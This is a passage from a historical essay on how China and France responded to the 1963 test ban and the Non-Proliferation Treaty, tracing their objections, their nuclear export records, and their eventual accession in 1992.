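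The protection also depended on Moscow's willingness to provide it. In the August statement, the Soviet government said that more nuclear states would add nothing to the socialist camp's defences, provided the camp was "regarded as a single whole". Hughes read this as a veiled threat to withdraw protection from China. At a conference against nuclear weapons in Hiroshima, the Soviet delegate recalled that his country had said bluntly it would use atomic weapons to defend China. His Chinese counterpart called the claim of Soviet protection an insult and said China could not trust it. De Gaulle had refused to depend on the weapons of his ally, the United States, for much the same reason.

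Moscow's best argument was probably that if it armed China, it could hardly object when the United States armed West Germany or Japan, and "the atomic cancer would spread throughout the entire globe". China wanted Moscow to allow the bomb on its own side of the Cold War and oppose it on the other, which the West would not have accepted. Moscow's argument is weaker because it had not always followed it. Hughes notes that as late as April 1963 the Soviet government threatened to respond in kind if the Western powers shared nuclear weapons among themselves.

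The Soviet government also said that two or three bombs would exhaust the Chinese economy and only cause the imperialists to aim more bombs at China. That October, Chen Yi told Japanese reporters that the Russians had mocked China for wanting nuclear weapons when its people did not have enough trousers, but that China must have modern weapons "even if China has to go without trousers". He expected a test to be several years away, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Bomb for China*, but China carried one out within twelve months.

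The Soviet government concluded that Beijing opposed the treaty because it wanted the bomb. It conceded that China could decide for itself whether to build one. But it refused to be equated with Washington, arguing that Soviet weapons served the socialist countries while American ones served imperialism. This argument would not have persuaded anyone who didn't already believe it, and after the summer of 1963 the Chinese leaders plainly did not.

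### Whether China meant its offer

Few governments supported the counter-proposal, and the world conference China wanted never met. American officials called the plan so sweeping and unrealistic that it stood little chance of serious consideration, and the Soviet government called it propaganda. Albania, North Korea and North Vietnam sided with China against the treaty. The North Vietnamese premier, Pham Van Dong, endorsed the conference in a letter to Zhou on 19 August (Pham, 1963, *Premier Pham Van Dong Supports Chinese Government Proposal*). Time reported that Nepal, Ceylon, Cambodia and Indonesia were slow to approve the test ban because they feared angering China or hoped for its support, but this did not amount to backing the Chinese plan. According to Moscow, more than 90 states had signed the treaty by 21 September.

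In his analysis for the Indian foreign ministry, Sinha argued that the plan was a tactic, and that Beijing made extreme demands to attack the treaty and to create a popular justification for its own bomb when nobody met them. India had fought a border war with China in 1962, so he was not neutral, but he had good evidence. In a letter of 14 June 1963, the Chinese Communist Party had told the Soviet party that proposals for general disarmament were necessary "to expose and combat the imperialists' arms expansion", though it added that a combined struggle might compel the imperialists to accept some kind of agreement. Sinha also quoted Chen Yi telling Japanese journalists in October that nuclear weapons were "a mark of a first-class power" and that China needed tests for its prestige.

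The Soviet government pointed out that China had recently called disarmament an illusion and then put together its plan from old Soviet proposals. It also noticed that by 1 September Beijing was asking only for a ban on using nuclear weapons, like the ban on poison gas.

Some evidence, however, suggests that China was serious about a nuclear-free zone in Asia and the Pacific. It had proposed one by 1960, long before it needed an answer to the test ban, and it also pursued the plan in private, where there was no audience to impress. The United States and China had no diplomatic relations, so their ambassadors to Poland met from time to time in Warsaw. On 7 August the Chinese ambassador, Wang Bingnan, gave his American counterpart, John Cabot, a draft joint announcement on the zone. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963), Cabot reported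 that Wang pressed for an early date for the next meeting to get an answer. Wang also asked how a few nuclear powers could take into their own hands issues that affected human destiny, and said that no major international question could be settled without China.

The draft asked a lot of the United States, which would have to withdraw all its military bases and nuclear weapons from the areas around China. China would be part of a nuclear-free zone. Cabot replied that general disarmament was impossible without verification, a reasonable objection because the plan did not provide for any.

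China's actions after its first test seem more telling. In July 1963 it had listed an end to all tests, including underground ones, among the first four measures it proposed. But on 22 November 1964, five weeks after its first explosion, People's Daily made clear that China would not join even a treaty that also banned underground tests. Beijing could say that it had only ever offered to stop testing as part of a package that also removed American bases, but it had also complained that the 1963 treaty was only partial.

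I think the Chinese leaders would probably have been glad if the superpowers had accepted their plan, because it would have removed the American forces they feared. But they must have known that the superpowers would not accept it, and they did not slow their weapons programme while they waited for replies.

### The statement of 16 October 1964

China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, and the government published its justification the same day. It repeated that the test ban was a fraud. As proof, it said that since the treaty the United States had carried out several dozen underground tests, had stationed nuclear submarines in Japan, and was preparing to share nuclear weapons with West Germany through a joint NATO force. The treaty permitted all of this, as American officials had openly said in 1963.

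The tone towards Moscow was much milder. The Chinese government named the Soviet Union as one of the treaty's three signatories but directed every specific complaint at the United States. It even complained of the American threat to East Germany and the other socialist states of Eastern Europe. The Soviet leadership had removed Khrushchev two days earlier, and China's leaders may have wanted to see what his successors would do.

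China said it was building the bomb to break the nuclear monopoly and eventually to eliminate nuclear weapons. It argued that the existing nuclear powers were arrogant because only they had the bomb: "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty." Once their opponents had it too, China argued, nuclear threats would lose their force and a complete ban would become more likely.

This is a serious argument about deterrence, and China had reason to make it because the United States had threatened it with nuclear weapons. It is much weaker as an argument about disarmament. Any country with a nuclear-armed enemy could use it, so it would justify the spread of weapons that China's own plan would have forbidden. The prediction in the argument also turned out badly, since the two superpowers kept testing for decades after China became a nuclear power.

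The government then promised that China would not strike first with nuclear weapons, whatever the situation. The pledge gave up little, because striking first would have been suicidal for a country with one tested device facing two huge arsenals. No other country could verify the pledge, but it set a standard that China could ask others to meet, and the new version of its proposal asked for something similar. The next day, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Appeal by China* (1964), Zhou again wrote to heads of government to propose a world summit.

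As a first step at the summit, the nuclear powers and countries that might soon become nuclear powers would promise not to use nuclear weapons against one another or anyone else. This step left out the measures on bases, the export ban and the end to testing, which had all come first in 1963. China could have accepted the new version without giving up its bomb or its next test.

### How China stopped without joining

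China carried out its last atmospheric test in 1980 and then tested only underground. In 1986 it announced that it would not test in the atmosphere again. Like France in 1974, it unilaterally adopted the main restriction it had refused to accept from others.

China gained another reason not to sign the test ban treaty when the government on Taiwan joined it on 23 August 1963. A week later People's Daily argued that if Beijing had signed as well, it would have fallen into a trap and helped create the impression that there were two Chinas. Moscow replied that it had told Washington during the negotiations that it would not recognise a signature from Taiwan. China had refused to sign three weeks before Taiwan joined, so Taiwan's signature cannot have been the original reason, but it may have helped to keep China out later.

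China conducted its final test on 29 July 1996 and began a moratorium the next day. In a statement circulated at the United Nations (Qin, 1996, *Letter dated 29 July 1996 from the Permanent Representative of China*), the government presented the moratorium as a response to the appeals of non-nuclear states and a step towards disarmament. It also said that over three decades it had built "a capable and effective nuclear self-defence force". China, like France, stopped testing once it had what it needed from the tests.

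The same statement repeated much of the 1963 programme. China still asked the nuclear states to bring home the weapons they had deployed abroad, to respect nuclear-free zones, and to negotiate a complete ban in which all states took part. It still wanted everyone to promise not to use nuclear weapons first. It no longer demanded the removal of all foreign bases, but it now also demanded that nobody build missile defences or space weapons that would upset the strategic balance. That China repeated demands for 33 years is some evidence that it meant them, though they would still have required more of Washington and Moscow than of Beijing.

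China also helped negotiate the new treaty, the CTBT, from the start of talks in January 1994 until they closed in August 1996, and it tested its last weapon during the talks. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that China signed second, after the United States as host. Unlike the 1963 treaty, which took effect without China, the CTBT cannot enter into force until China ratifies it.

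## France and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 to 1992

When the French government asked parliament in January 1992 for permission to join the NPT, it stressed how little membership would change for France. The government told the Senate in its *Projet de loi autorisant l'adhésion au Traité sur la non-prolifération* (1992) that joining would bring no extra inspections, that nothing in the treaty legally limited French testing, and that France's export rules already met the treaty's requirements. Only the point about exports might have been in doubt in 1968, so France must have stayed out for 24 years for some reason other than protecting its weapons programme.

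### The empty seat at Geneva

Most of the formal negotiations took place in Geneva, in an eighteen-nation committee chaired jointly by the United States and the Soviet Union. France refused to take its seat, according to Goldschmidt's *La négociation du Traité sur la non-prolifération des armes nucléaires (TNP)*. French diplomats announced this decision from the outset.

In 1992 the French government gave as its first reason for having rejected the treaty that the negotiators had met in a body where France did not sit. Outsider states usually complain that nobody consulted them, but France could have sat in that body and chose not to, which the government did not mention.

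French officials watched from a distance as Washington and Moscow settled the treaty's text, and described the process in a confidential Foreign Ministry paper of April 1968, *The Question of the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. By their account, the two governments agreed on the first two articles in the autumn of 1966 and accepted no changes to the wording after that. In August 1967 they presented a joint draft that left the article on inspections blank. Sweden then proposed an article that would have put every state under inspection, nuclear or not, and the committee's American and Soviet chairmen asked it not to discuss the proposal. In January 1968 the two governments produced their own article, which surprised even their allies.

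France's partners in Euratom, the European atomic energy community, worried that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would replace Euratom's own. They tried to draw France into the dispute over inspections but failed. France was the only Euratom member with nuclear weapons, so it might have had more influence in Geneva than the others, but it did not try to use that influence.

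### A refusal with a promise attached

On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly voted 95 to 4, with 21 abstentions, to recommend the treaty (UN General Assembly, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 1968). France abstained, and a British minister told Parliament that the other abstainers included India, Brazil, Argentina, Spain and twelve African countries (Hansard, *Nuclear weapons and non proliferation*).

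Before the vote, the French delegate, Armand Bérard, said that for France the real issue was effective nuclear disarmament. His government would neither condemn the treaty nor advise anyone to sign it. He added that France, like other countries, did not want nuclear weapons to spread, and that it would behave "exactly as the States which decide to adhere to it". Under the reasoning the International Court of Justice later applied to France's statements on atmospheric tests, this public promise might have been legally binding if France had intended it to be.

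The ministry was pleased with the result. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The treaty on the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1968), written that July, reported that no delegation had reproached France and that many non-nuclear states agreed with some French arguments "without daring to express them themselves". The ministry had an obvious interest in believing this, but the nuclear powers do seem to have been content, and a British minister repeated the French assurance to the House of Commons without complaint (Hansard (1968)).

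The April paper, which the ministry did not write for the United Nations, described the treaty negotiation as part of a joint American and Soviet effort to "consolidate the current world equilibrium under their dual control", and gave this as the main reason for France's reservations. This was almost explicitly a charge of condominium. In 1963 de Gaulle had mostly complained that the test ban left two rivals with enormous arsenals, but by 1968 his diplomats were objecting that the two had become partners. They also wrote that the treaty would "consolidate nuclear monopolies and legalize discrimination between States" without being a real measure of disarmament.

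The paper was confidential and so not meant to win over foreign governments, which makes it better evidence of sincerity than Bérard's speech. But it went to French embassies, so it may have been meant partly to give ambassadors a line to take.

France also applied this principle rather selectively, since the monopoly it complained about included France. According to an archive's summary of one diplomatic record, *Pages 111-112 from rg 0380 ud-wx-1343-q container 3* (2023), the French themselves spoke of a monopoly of five nuclear powers, and thought that nuclear weapons were not very likely to spread and that the small powers could be controlled. Bérard's promise followed recommendations that Francis Perrin, the head of France's atomic energy commission, had given the government in February 1967. In his note, *French foreign policy in terms of atomic armaments*, Perrin observed that the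 five countries with the bomb were also the five permanent members of the Security Council, and argued that this was no accident. This suggests that he probably did not object to states having different ranks.

France could have reduced the discrimination a little by accepting inspections of its non-military nuclear plants. The United States and Britain had said they would open theirs to the IAEA, so that the non-nuclear states would not be the only ones inspected. France did not object to others doing this but would not accept such inspections itself, according to the summary of another telegram, *Pages 69-70 from rg 0380 ud-wx-1343-q container 3* (2023).

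France could also have tried to wreck the treaty. To make signing more attractive, its sponsors wanted the Security Council to pass a resolution promising help to non-nuclear states attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons. France was the only member likely to veto it. In late March the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out the arguments in *Guarantees for non-nuclear-weapon States, Draft resolution of the Security Council* (1968). The ministry disliked that the resolution sorted states into classes and was plainly aimed at China. It also worried that any nuclear power in a dispute with a non-nuclear country might be denounced as a potential nuclear aggressor. It thought this would hardly matter to the superpowers but could hurt a nuclear power whose conventional forces were too weak to protect it.

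But a veto would have offended the non-nuclear states and forced France to explain when it might use nuclear weapons against them. The ministry leaned towards abstaining, and in June France told the Council it would do so. China denounced the treaty as a conspiracy. France made much the same accusation in its internal papers but let the treaty go through.

### The benefit of a non-nuclear Germany

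One reason for this restraint may have been West Germany. In 1954 the West German government had promised its Western allies not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. The NPT would extend this commitment to the Soviet bloc and add international inspections. The French ministry believed that this was Moscow's main objective and West Germany could hardly avoid signing.

France had wanted for years to hold West Germany to its promise not to make nuclear weapons. When de Gaulle returned to power in June 1958, his first foreign policy decision was to stop talks on nuclear cooperation with West Germany and Italy. In the spring of 1960, Prime Minister Michel Debré received a letter, described by the Wilson Center, warning that without Euratom's controls France might have to either give up enforcing the German promise or accept equivalent controls that would interfere with its own weapons programme.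 The NPT offered a way out because it put inspectors in West Germany but not in French military plants.

A German signature would protect France whether or not France signed. By staying outside the treaty, France remained free to set its own export policy and avoided the duty to negotiate on disarmament. American officials seem to have concluded for this reason that the French objections were partly hypocritical.

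Soutou (2011), a historian of French foreign policy who has worked in the French archives, rejects that conclusion in *La France et la non-prolifération nucléaire*. He points out that de Gaulle often said West Germany could build a bomb if it decided to, with or without a treaty. In Soutou's account, de Gaulle therefore expected little from the NPT and also saw it as a setback. When Bonn accepted the treaty in principle to improve relations with Moscow, he saw less chance of achieving his own goal of a Western Europe able to defend itself independently of Washington.

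This is a good argument against the idea that de Gaulle secretly welcomed the treaty, but it does not show that he would have accepted a German bomb. His 1958 decision suggests that he would not have. France did benefit from Germany's renunciation of nuclear weapons without taking on the duties of a treaty member, whether or not that was why it refused to sign.

Soutou's main explanation for the refusal is less convincing. He says France rejected both treaties chiefly because of its nuclear force, but the NPT did not restrict that force. His other reasons fit better. De Gaulle could not accept a permanent legal inequality between states and thought nobody could enforce one for long. He also resented that Washington shared nuclear knowledge with Britain but refused to share it with France.

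### Selling reactors to Iraq and a plutonium plant to Pakistan

Whether France behaved as the treaty's parties did depends mostly on what nuclear technology it sold, and under what safeguards.

France had a poor record on non-proliferation before the treaty existed. In October 1956 it decided to help Israel build a reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium, in return for Israel's part in the Suez invasion, and this led to the Israeli bomb. De Gaulle ordered an end to the cooperation when he realised how far it had gone, but French officials and companies stalled, and Soutou doubts that they really carried out the order until much later.

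The next wave of sales came after the 1973 oil shock. France needed to pay for expensive oil, and its atomic energy commission was building an industry that could supply every stage of the nuclear fuel cycle. Between 1974 and 1976 Saddam Hussein negotiated the purchase of a 70-megawatt research reactor that ran on uranium enriched to 93 percent, which is usable in a weapon. France was to supply more than 50 kilograms of this uranium a year, enough for four or five bombs. The contract provided for IAEA inspections, but Soutou notes that Iraq could have diverted one quarterly delivery of 13 kilograms, enough for a test. It could also have used the reactor to make plutonium. Israel bombed the site in 1981.

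In 1976 France also agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Pakistan had not joined the NPT.

The NPT did not clearly forbid its parties to make either sale. It encourages them to share peaceful nuclear technology with other members, and Iraq had ratified it in 1969. It also lets them sell to countries outside the treaty, such as Pakistan, if what they sell is open to inspection. Some parties made similar sales. West Germany agreed to sell Brazil eight reactors and a reprocessing plant, and in 1978 Italy sold Iraq equipment for extracting plutonium. France could therefore claim to have behaved like the parties, though partly because some of them had behaved badly too. By any stricter standard, it did not keep its promise. Soutou thinks France probably contributed a lot to Pakistan's bomb, and that French governments deserve no credit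 for Iraq's failure to get one.

French policy began to change in the same years. India's nuclear test in 1974 had shown that existing controls were not enough. That December, President Giscard d'Estaing agreed with President Gerald Ford that France would join secret talks in London among the countries that exported nuclear technology, including the Soviet Union. France accepted the treaty's export rules as written and the group's common guidelines. But it refused the American demand for full-scope safeguards, which required buyers to open all their nuclear plants to inspection, including those built without foreign help.

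So France was willing to help write rules with the superpowers when it had something they needed. It joined the London talks, negotiated a weaker version of the American proposal, and kept control of its export policy. Many developing countries then denounced the guidelines as a way for a few suppliers, now including France, to restrict the technology the NPT had promised them, a complaint much like the one France had made about the superpowers.

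In the summer of 1976 Giscard replaced his prime minister, Jacques Chirac, who had negotiated the Iraqi and Pakistani deals. In September he set up a council under his own authority to decide on sensitive exports, and the next month it turned down an Iranian request for a reprocessing plant. France continued its deliveries to Iraq, but in 1978 it stopped delivering equipment for the Pakistani plant after Pakistan refused a new design that could not make weapons-grade plutonium. By then Pakistan apparently had the plans for the original design.

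In a foreign ministry planning paper of September 1976, Soutou found one reason for the change. De Gaulle had believed that more nuclear powers would weaken the superpowers' hegemony, but French officials were starting to conclude that the spread of the bomb would leave the superpowers' position unchanged and reduce the importance of a middle-sized power like France. On this view, France shared the superpowers' interest in keeping the number of nuclear states small.

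Relations with Washington had improved too. From 1970 the Americans gave the French weapons programme limited help, telling French designers which of their own ideas were the most promising. Soutou observes that France largely stopped spreading nuclear technology once the two countries reached this kind of understanding. In *La France contre la bombe* (reviewed by Mangin, 2016), the political scientist Florent Pouponneau nevertheless presents French support for non-proliferation as both a tactical choice and a way of contesting American hegemony. The dispute over full-scope safeguards fits this reading, because French officials suspected that the Americans wanted them in order to hold back French industry.

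### Why France joined in 1992

France sent an observer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in August 1990. On 3 June 1991 President François Mitterrand announced, as part of a global arms control plan, that France would join the treaty. In September the government accepted full-scope safeguards, which ended new nuclear sales to India, Pakistan and Israel, among others. It sent the accession bill to the Senate in January 1992 and deposited the instrument of accession on 3 August, the date given in *France Signed the NPT* (1992), a short archive entry.

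Beijing announced its decision to join the treaty in August 1991, two months after Mitterrand announced France's, so the Chinese decision did not cause the French one. If either decision influenced the other, the French one probably put pressure on China. The Los Angeles Times' *After 2 Decades, France to Sign Nuclear Weapons Pact* (1991) reported that the French move left China isolated as the only major nuclear power outside the treaty.

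The evidence better supports the Gulf War as a reason for France's decision to join the treaty. The government told the Senate that the war had made the world more worried than ever about the spread of nuclear weapons. Guy Cabanel, the senator who examined the bill, also placed the decision in the aftermath of the war (Cabanel (1992), in *Rapport sur le projet de loi autorisant l'adhésion au Traité*). President Bush had presented an arms control plan for the Middle East five days before Mitterrand announced his own plan. It would have been awkward for France to propose rules for the whole world while refusing the main one, the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

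Iraq's hidden nuclear programme is a less obvious reason for France to have joined the NPT. Iraq had developed its nuclear capability as a member of the treaty, as Cabanel noted, which was more a reason to strengthen inspections than for France to join. In its explanation to the Senate, the government did not mention the reactor France had sold to Iraq.

There is little evidence that the approaching 1995 conference drove France's decision to join the treaty, although it gave France reasons to do so. The parties would decide there, by majority vote, how long to extend the treaty, and France could vote only if it joined. France also had a stake in the outcome, since Mexico and other non-aligned states had said in 1990 that they would make an extension conditional on a complete test ban. Cabanel thought the extension was imperative and that new members would make the treaty more credible. But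 the government merely described the conference when it went through the treaty's articles.

The end of the Cold War seems to be the best explanation for France's decision to join the treaty, though it did not remove France's stated objections. The treaty's text had not changed since 1968, and it still allowed five states to have nuclear weapons while forbidding them to every other member. The US and Soviet arsenals also had not shrunk enough to meet France's own standard. In his June 1991 plan, Mitterrand repeated that France would join in nuclear disarmament only after the gap between its arsenal and theirs had narrowed.

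By then the rivalry between the two blocs had ended, and with it most of the fear that their leaders would divide the world between them. When the government explained to the Senate why France had refused the treaty in 1968, it mentioned the Geneva committee, the discrimination that developing countries had complained of, and the need for détente and real disarmament. It left out American and Soviet "dual control", which the ministry had called the main reason at the time. The government may have dropped this charge because it no longer made sense or because it was no longer polite. CEA's *Les premières décisions françaises* (2026) also links the rethinking of French nuclear policy in these years to the end of the Cold War, along with diplomatic and domestic considerations.

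Joining also required little further change from France, which had been tightening its export rules since the mid-1970s. Cabanel called accession an essentially political gesture. Staying out was getting harder to defend, since 145 states were already parties and the European Community was moving towards a common foreign policy. The government gave these reasons in public, but Mitterrand's private ones may have been different. Soutou found even less in the open archives for the years after the 1970s than for the decade before.

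Mitterrand still distrusted great powers acting as a committee. At the G7 summit in London in July 1991, six weeks after he announced that France would join the NPT, he opposed a working group on arms sales and non-proliferation. He objected that the G7 should not be "le directoire du monde", the world's board of directors. He wanted the United Nations, where France had a veto, to do the work instead.

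## China and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 to 1992

Unlike France, which chose to leave its seat at the Geneva talks empty, China had no seat. The rival government on Taiwan represented China at the United Nations until 1971, so Beijing took no part in negotiating the NPT and had no vote when the General Assembly recommended it on 12 June 1968. People's Daily responded the next day with a commentary that Peking Review (1968) printed in English. The commentary appeared in the third year of the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies inside his own party, and its language was fierce.

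### The attack of June 1968

The commentator called the treaty a "nuclear fraud" that the United States and the Soviet Union had hatched together. As evidence, he cited American leaders who had described it as the "child" of co-operation between the two countries. He argued that they needed each other because revolution threatened them both. Much of the same issue describes student strikes and occupations from Rome to Tokyo, so that threat may have seemed more plausible in Beijing then than it does now.

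He then said that the treaty let Washington and Moscow go on making nuclear weapons and adding bases, without promising not to use the weapons against countries that had none. Those countries lost "their right to develop nuclear weapons for self-defence". He quoted a proverb about magistrates who may burn down houses while the common people may not even light lamps. He called the NPT a "thoroughly unequal treaty", echoing the term Chinese people use for the treaties that foreign powers forced on China in the nineteenth century, and judged it worse than the test ban.

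Most of this is accurate. The NPT does divide states in this way, and it contains no promise not to attack non-nuclear states with nuclear weapons. The commentator's claim that it also restricted peaceful atomic energy is weaker, because the treaty affirms a right to it, subject to inspections. He also wrote as if only the United States and the Soviet Union would enjoy the treaty's privileges, but China would have had the same ones because it had tested a bomb in 1964.

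The commentator's third complaint was that the treaty was part of a plot against China. The treaty's sponsors were also offering Security Council help to non-nuclear treaty members facing nuclear attack. He said this would turn those countries into "protectorates" and put India and China's other neighbours under an American and Soviet "nuclear umbrella". French diplomats had also privately concluded that the Security Council resolution offering this help was aimed at China. But India abstained in the General Assembly vote on the treaty and never joined it.

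The treaty also benefited China by binding nearby American allies, much as it benefited France by binding West Germany. According to the State Department's status list, South Korea and the government on Taiwan signed on 1 July 1968, the day the treaty opened for signature, and Japan signed in February 1970. All three eventually ratified it, which committed them to having no nuclear weapons and to accepting inspectors. China got this benefit without joining, and the commentary does not mention it.

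Taiwan's signature made joining more awkward for Beijing. The United States recognised the government on Taiwan as the government of China until 1979, so for a decade one of the treaty's three sponsors counted China as a member. But the signature cannot explain Beijing's original refusal, because People's Daily had attacked the treaty more than two weeks before Taiwan signed.

### From collusion to rivalry

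The People's Republic took over China's seat at the United Nations in October 1971, and its argument changed over the next few years. In 1968 it had portrayed the Soviet Union as a socialist state that had sold out, the "chief accomplice" of the United States. President Richard Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972. On 1 October that year, the party newspaper, the party's theoretical journal and the army daily jointly declared that the Soviet Union, not the United States, was China's most dangerous enemy. The New Zealand Press Association's *China Names Enemy*, carrying an Agence France-Presse report, said this was the first time China had said so officially.

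By 1974 China feared the Soviet Union and had begun to deal with the United States, so it could not easily go on describing the two as a single conspiracy. Its new argument is clearest in a speech that Deng Xiaoping, then a vice-premier, gave to the UN General Assembly on 10 April 1974 (Deng, 1974, *Speech By Chairman of the Delegation of the People's Republic of China*). The session was about raw materials and development, but Deng described the whole international order. He placed the two superpowers in the First World, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America in the Third, and the remaining developed countries in between. He said that both superpowers wanted to dominate the world, but called the Soviet one "especially vicious".

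In 1968 People's Daily had treated a Soviet-American agreement as proof that the two were partners. Six years later, Deng still talked about collusion, but he made it secondary to their rivalry. He said compromise between the superpowers could only be "partial, temporary and relative", while their contest was permanent. He dismissed their talks on limiting strategic weapons and reducing forces as empty, and called their agreements "a facade and a deception" that prepared the way for fiercer competition.

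French officials had moved in the opposite direction during the 1960s, from calling the superpowers rivals to writing about their "dual control". Each government's relations with Washington and Moscow had changed, but neither government had learned anything new about what the treaties said. The charge of condominium seems to have followed those relations more closely than the content of the treaties.

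The word "fraud" survived the change. A headline in Peking Review (1976) used it for a Soviet-American cover for the nuclear arms race.

The new argument also let China speak for the Third World. Chiao (1974), who led the Chinese delegation that autumn, told the General Assembly that the Third World had become the main force in the struggle against "the two hegemonic powers". Zhan (2022), in *China and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968-1992)*, largely accepts this account, writing that China resisted the NPT because it stood with the Third World against the nuclear monopoly.

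But much of the Third World had joined the treaty. By the time Deng spoke, the State Department's list of parties included more than 40 countries from Asia, Africa and Latin America, among them Mexico, Nigeria and Iran. Many of them had complaints about the treaty that China could accurately voice, but it could not claim that developing countries in general shared its decision to stay out. India, Brazil and Argentina did stay out, and two of them were large countries that wanted to keep their nuclear options open.

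China did meet one request from non-nuclear states in these years. Latin American governments had agreed under the Treaty of Tlatelolco to keep their region free of nuclear weapons, and they wanted the nuclear powers to sign a protocol promising to respect this and never to use or threaten to use such weapons against them. Peking Review (1972) printed the foreign minister's statement of support next to an article on the Soviet refusal. China signed the protocol in 1973, according to Leveringhaus (2017) in *Resurgent China and Global Nuclear Politics*. The promise required little of China, which had no quarrel with Latin America and had already said it would never use nuclear weapons first. But it was legally binding, and People's Daily had complained that the NPT lacked this kind of promise.

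### Whether other countries should have the bomb

For a while, China said that more nuclear powers would help break the nuclear monopoly. In September 1965 a London Times correspondent asked the foreign minister, Chen Yi, whether China would share its nuclear knowledge with developing countries. *Vice-Premier Chen Yi Answers Questions Put by Correspondents* (Chen, 1966) records that he hoped Asian and African countries would be able to make atom bombs themselves, and that he thought it would be better if more countries had them.

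Chen was much less generous about helping other countries build bombs. China would help with reactors, and several countries had already asked, but he called Chinese help with bombs "not realistic". He said any country with a fair industrial and scientific base could make one with or without China. China had been furious when Moscow broke its promise to hand over a sample bomb, but China was making no such promise to anyone. Chen also said that people should not overrate atom bombs, because two decades of American threats had achieved nothing. If he was right, it is hard to see what Asia and Africa would have gained from having them.

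The best-documented exception is Pakistan. American officials concluded in the early 1980s that China was helping Pakistan's weapons programme. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the engineer who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment, later wrote that China had supplied a bomb design and weapons-grade uranium, which China has never admitted. Khan was defending himself after his own government had detained him for selling nuclear technology abroad, so his account is weak evidence on its own. But when Libya gave up its weapons programme, it handed over bomb documents bought from Khan's network, and some of them were in Chinese. The public evidence that China supplied the design is therefore stronger than the evidence that it supplied the uranium, which rests more heavily on Khan's account.

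China was not a party to the NPT when it helped Pakistan, so the help broke no treaty, but it does weaken the argument China made in 1968. If China had believed that non-nuclear states in general needed the bomb to defend themselves, it would probably have helped several or none. It seems to have helped only its neighbour Pakistan, which had fought three wars with India. China had also fought India, and that rivalry explains the help better than opposition to the nuclear monopoly does.

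In 1984 the premier, Zhao Ziyang, said that China did not favour the spread of nuclear weapons and did not help other countries to develop them. This repeated Chen's 1965 position on helping other countries but reversed his position on the spread of the weapons. In August 1991 the next premier, Li Peng, claimed that China had never supported proliferation. That is hard to reconcile with Chen's answer, which the government had published in English, or with what happened in Pakistan.

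### Joining one institution at a time

China joined the nuclear institutions slowly, starting with those that required the least of it. In 1980 it joined the disarmament conference in Geneva, the successor to the committee that had negotiated the NPT. Membership did not oblige China to change its weapons or exports. It allowed China to speak in the negotiations and, because the conference works by consensus, to block them. A reform in the late 1970s had also ended the joint American and Soviet chairmanship, to which both France and China had objected.

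In 1984 China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China voluntarily opened its civilian facilities to the agency, under an inspection agreement signed in September 1988 and in force a year later. As a nuclear-weapon state, China could choose which plants to offer, and its military plants stayed closed. Membership gave China a say in the body that wrote the inspection rules and, together with its 1984 pledge, made it a more acceptable customer for foreign reactors.

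Several smaller commitments followed. China signed two protocols to the South Pacific nuclear-free zone treaty in 1987 and joined a convention on guarding nuclear material in 1989. In February 1991 it joined the treaty that bans nuclear weapons from the seabed, where it had none to remove. Washington and Moscow had drafted that treaty together in Geneva, much as they had drafted the NPT, so by then China evidently no longer rejected a treaty just because the superpowers had written it.

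On 10 August 1991 Li Peng told the visiting Japanese prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, that China had decided "in principle" to join the NPT. A foreign ministry spokesman added that China would attach no conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty*. The standing committee of China's parliament approved the decision on 29 December, and China acceded in March 1992. The US State Department's *Accession by France to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992) dates the accession to 9 March. The department's status list gives 17 March, but it records only papers deposited in Washington, and China had probably deposited its papers with one of the treaty's other two sponsors first.

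The NPT restricted China more than the earlier steps had, mainly in what it could sell. China was now legally bound not to help any non-nuclear state make nuclear weapons, and it could export nuclear material to such states only under safeguards. In return, it gained recognition as a nuclear-weapon state, which carried a veto over amendments, and a vote at the 1995 conference.

The new duty on exports took some years to have its full effect. In the mid-1990s the United States accused a Chinese company of selling magnets to Pakistan for uranium-enrichment centrifuges at a plant closed to inspectors. In May 1996, four years after joining the treaty, China made a further promise not to help nuclear facilities outside IAEA safeguards.

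### The statement of accession

China joined without reservations, but it attached a statement that repeats much of its old criticism in milder language. In the translation in the State Department's status list, China says that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons is "not an end in itself" and is only a step towards abolishing them. It says that the treaty will gain real authority only when disarmament makes substantial progress. It also says that the countries with the largest arsenals must go first, by ending the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons and by making drastic cuts.

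China made five specific demands. It wanted every nuclear-weapon state to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and never to use or threaten to use them against non-nuclear states. It also wanted these states to respect nuclear-free zones and bring home the nuclear weapons they kept abroad, and it asked the major space powers to stop developing space weapons. The promise to non-nuclear states would repair the omission that People's Daily had pointed out in 1968. The demands about nuclear-free zones and weapons kept abroad came from the 1963 plan, but China dropped that plan's call to close every foreign military base.

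China had already made the first two promises. In 1996 the Chinese government said it was the only nuclear-weapon state that had made both and kept them. China therefore gave up little by making these demands, but it kept making them after it joined the treaty. In April 1995 it sent the review conference a separate statement on the subject (Chinese government, *Letter Dated 25 April 1995 from the Permanent Representative*, 1995).

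The statement leaves out some of China's old criticism. It does not mention a fraud, an unequal treaty or a nuclear monopoly, and it refers to the United States and the Soviet Union only as countries with large arsenals, without accusing them of acting together. It also leaves out the right of non-nuclear states to arm themselves, which had been the centre of China's argument in 1968. China could hardly have claimed that right for others while joining a treaty that denies it to them. It said it was joining out of consideration for the "aspirations and demands" of the non-nuclear states, in whose name it had rejected the treaty in 1968.

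China also changed its proposal for a world conference. In 1963 it wanted a meeting of all heads of government, but in 1992 it wanted a "widely representative" one with all the nuclear-weapon states taking part. The new wording guaranteed the five nuclear powers a place and left open which other countries would attend.

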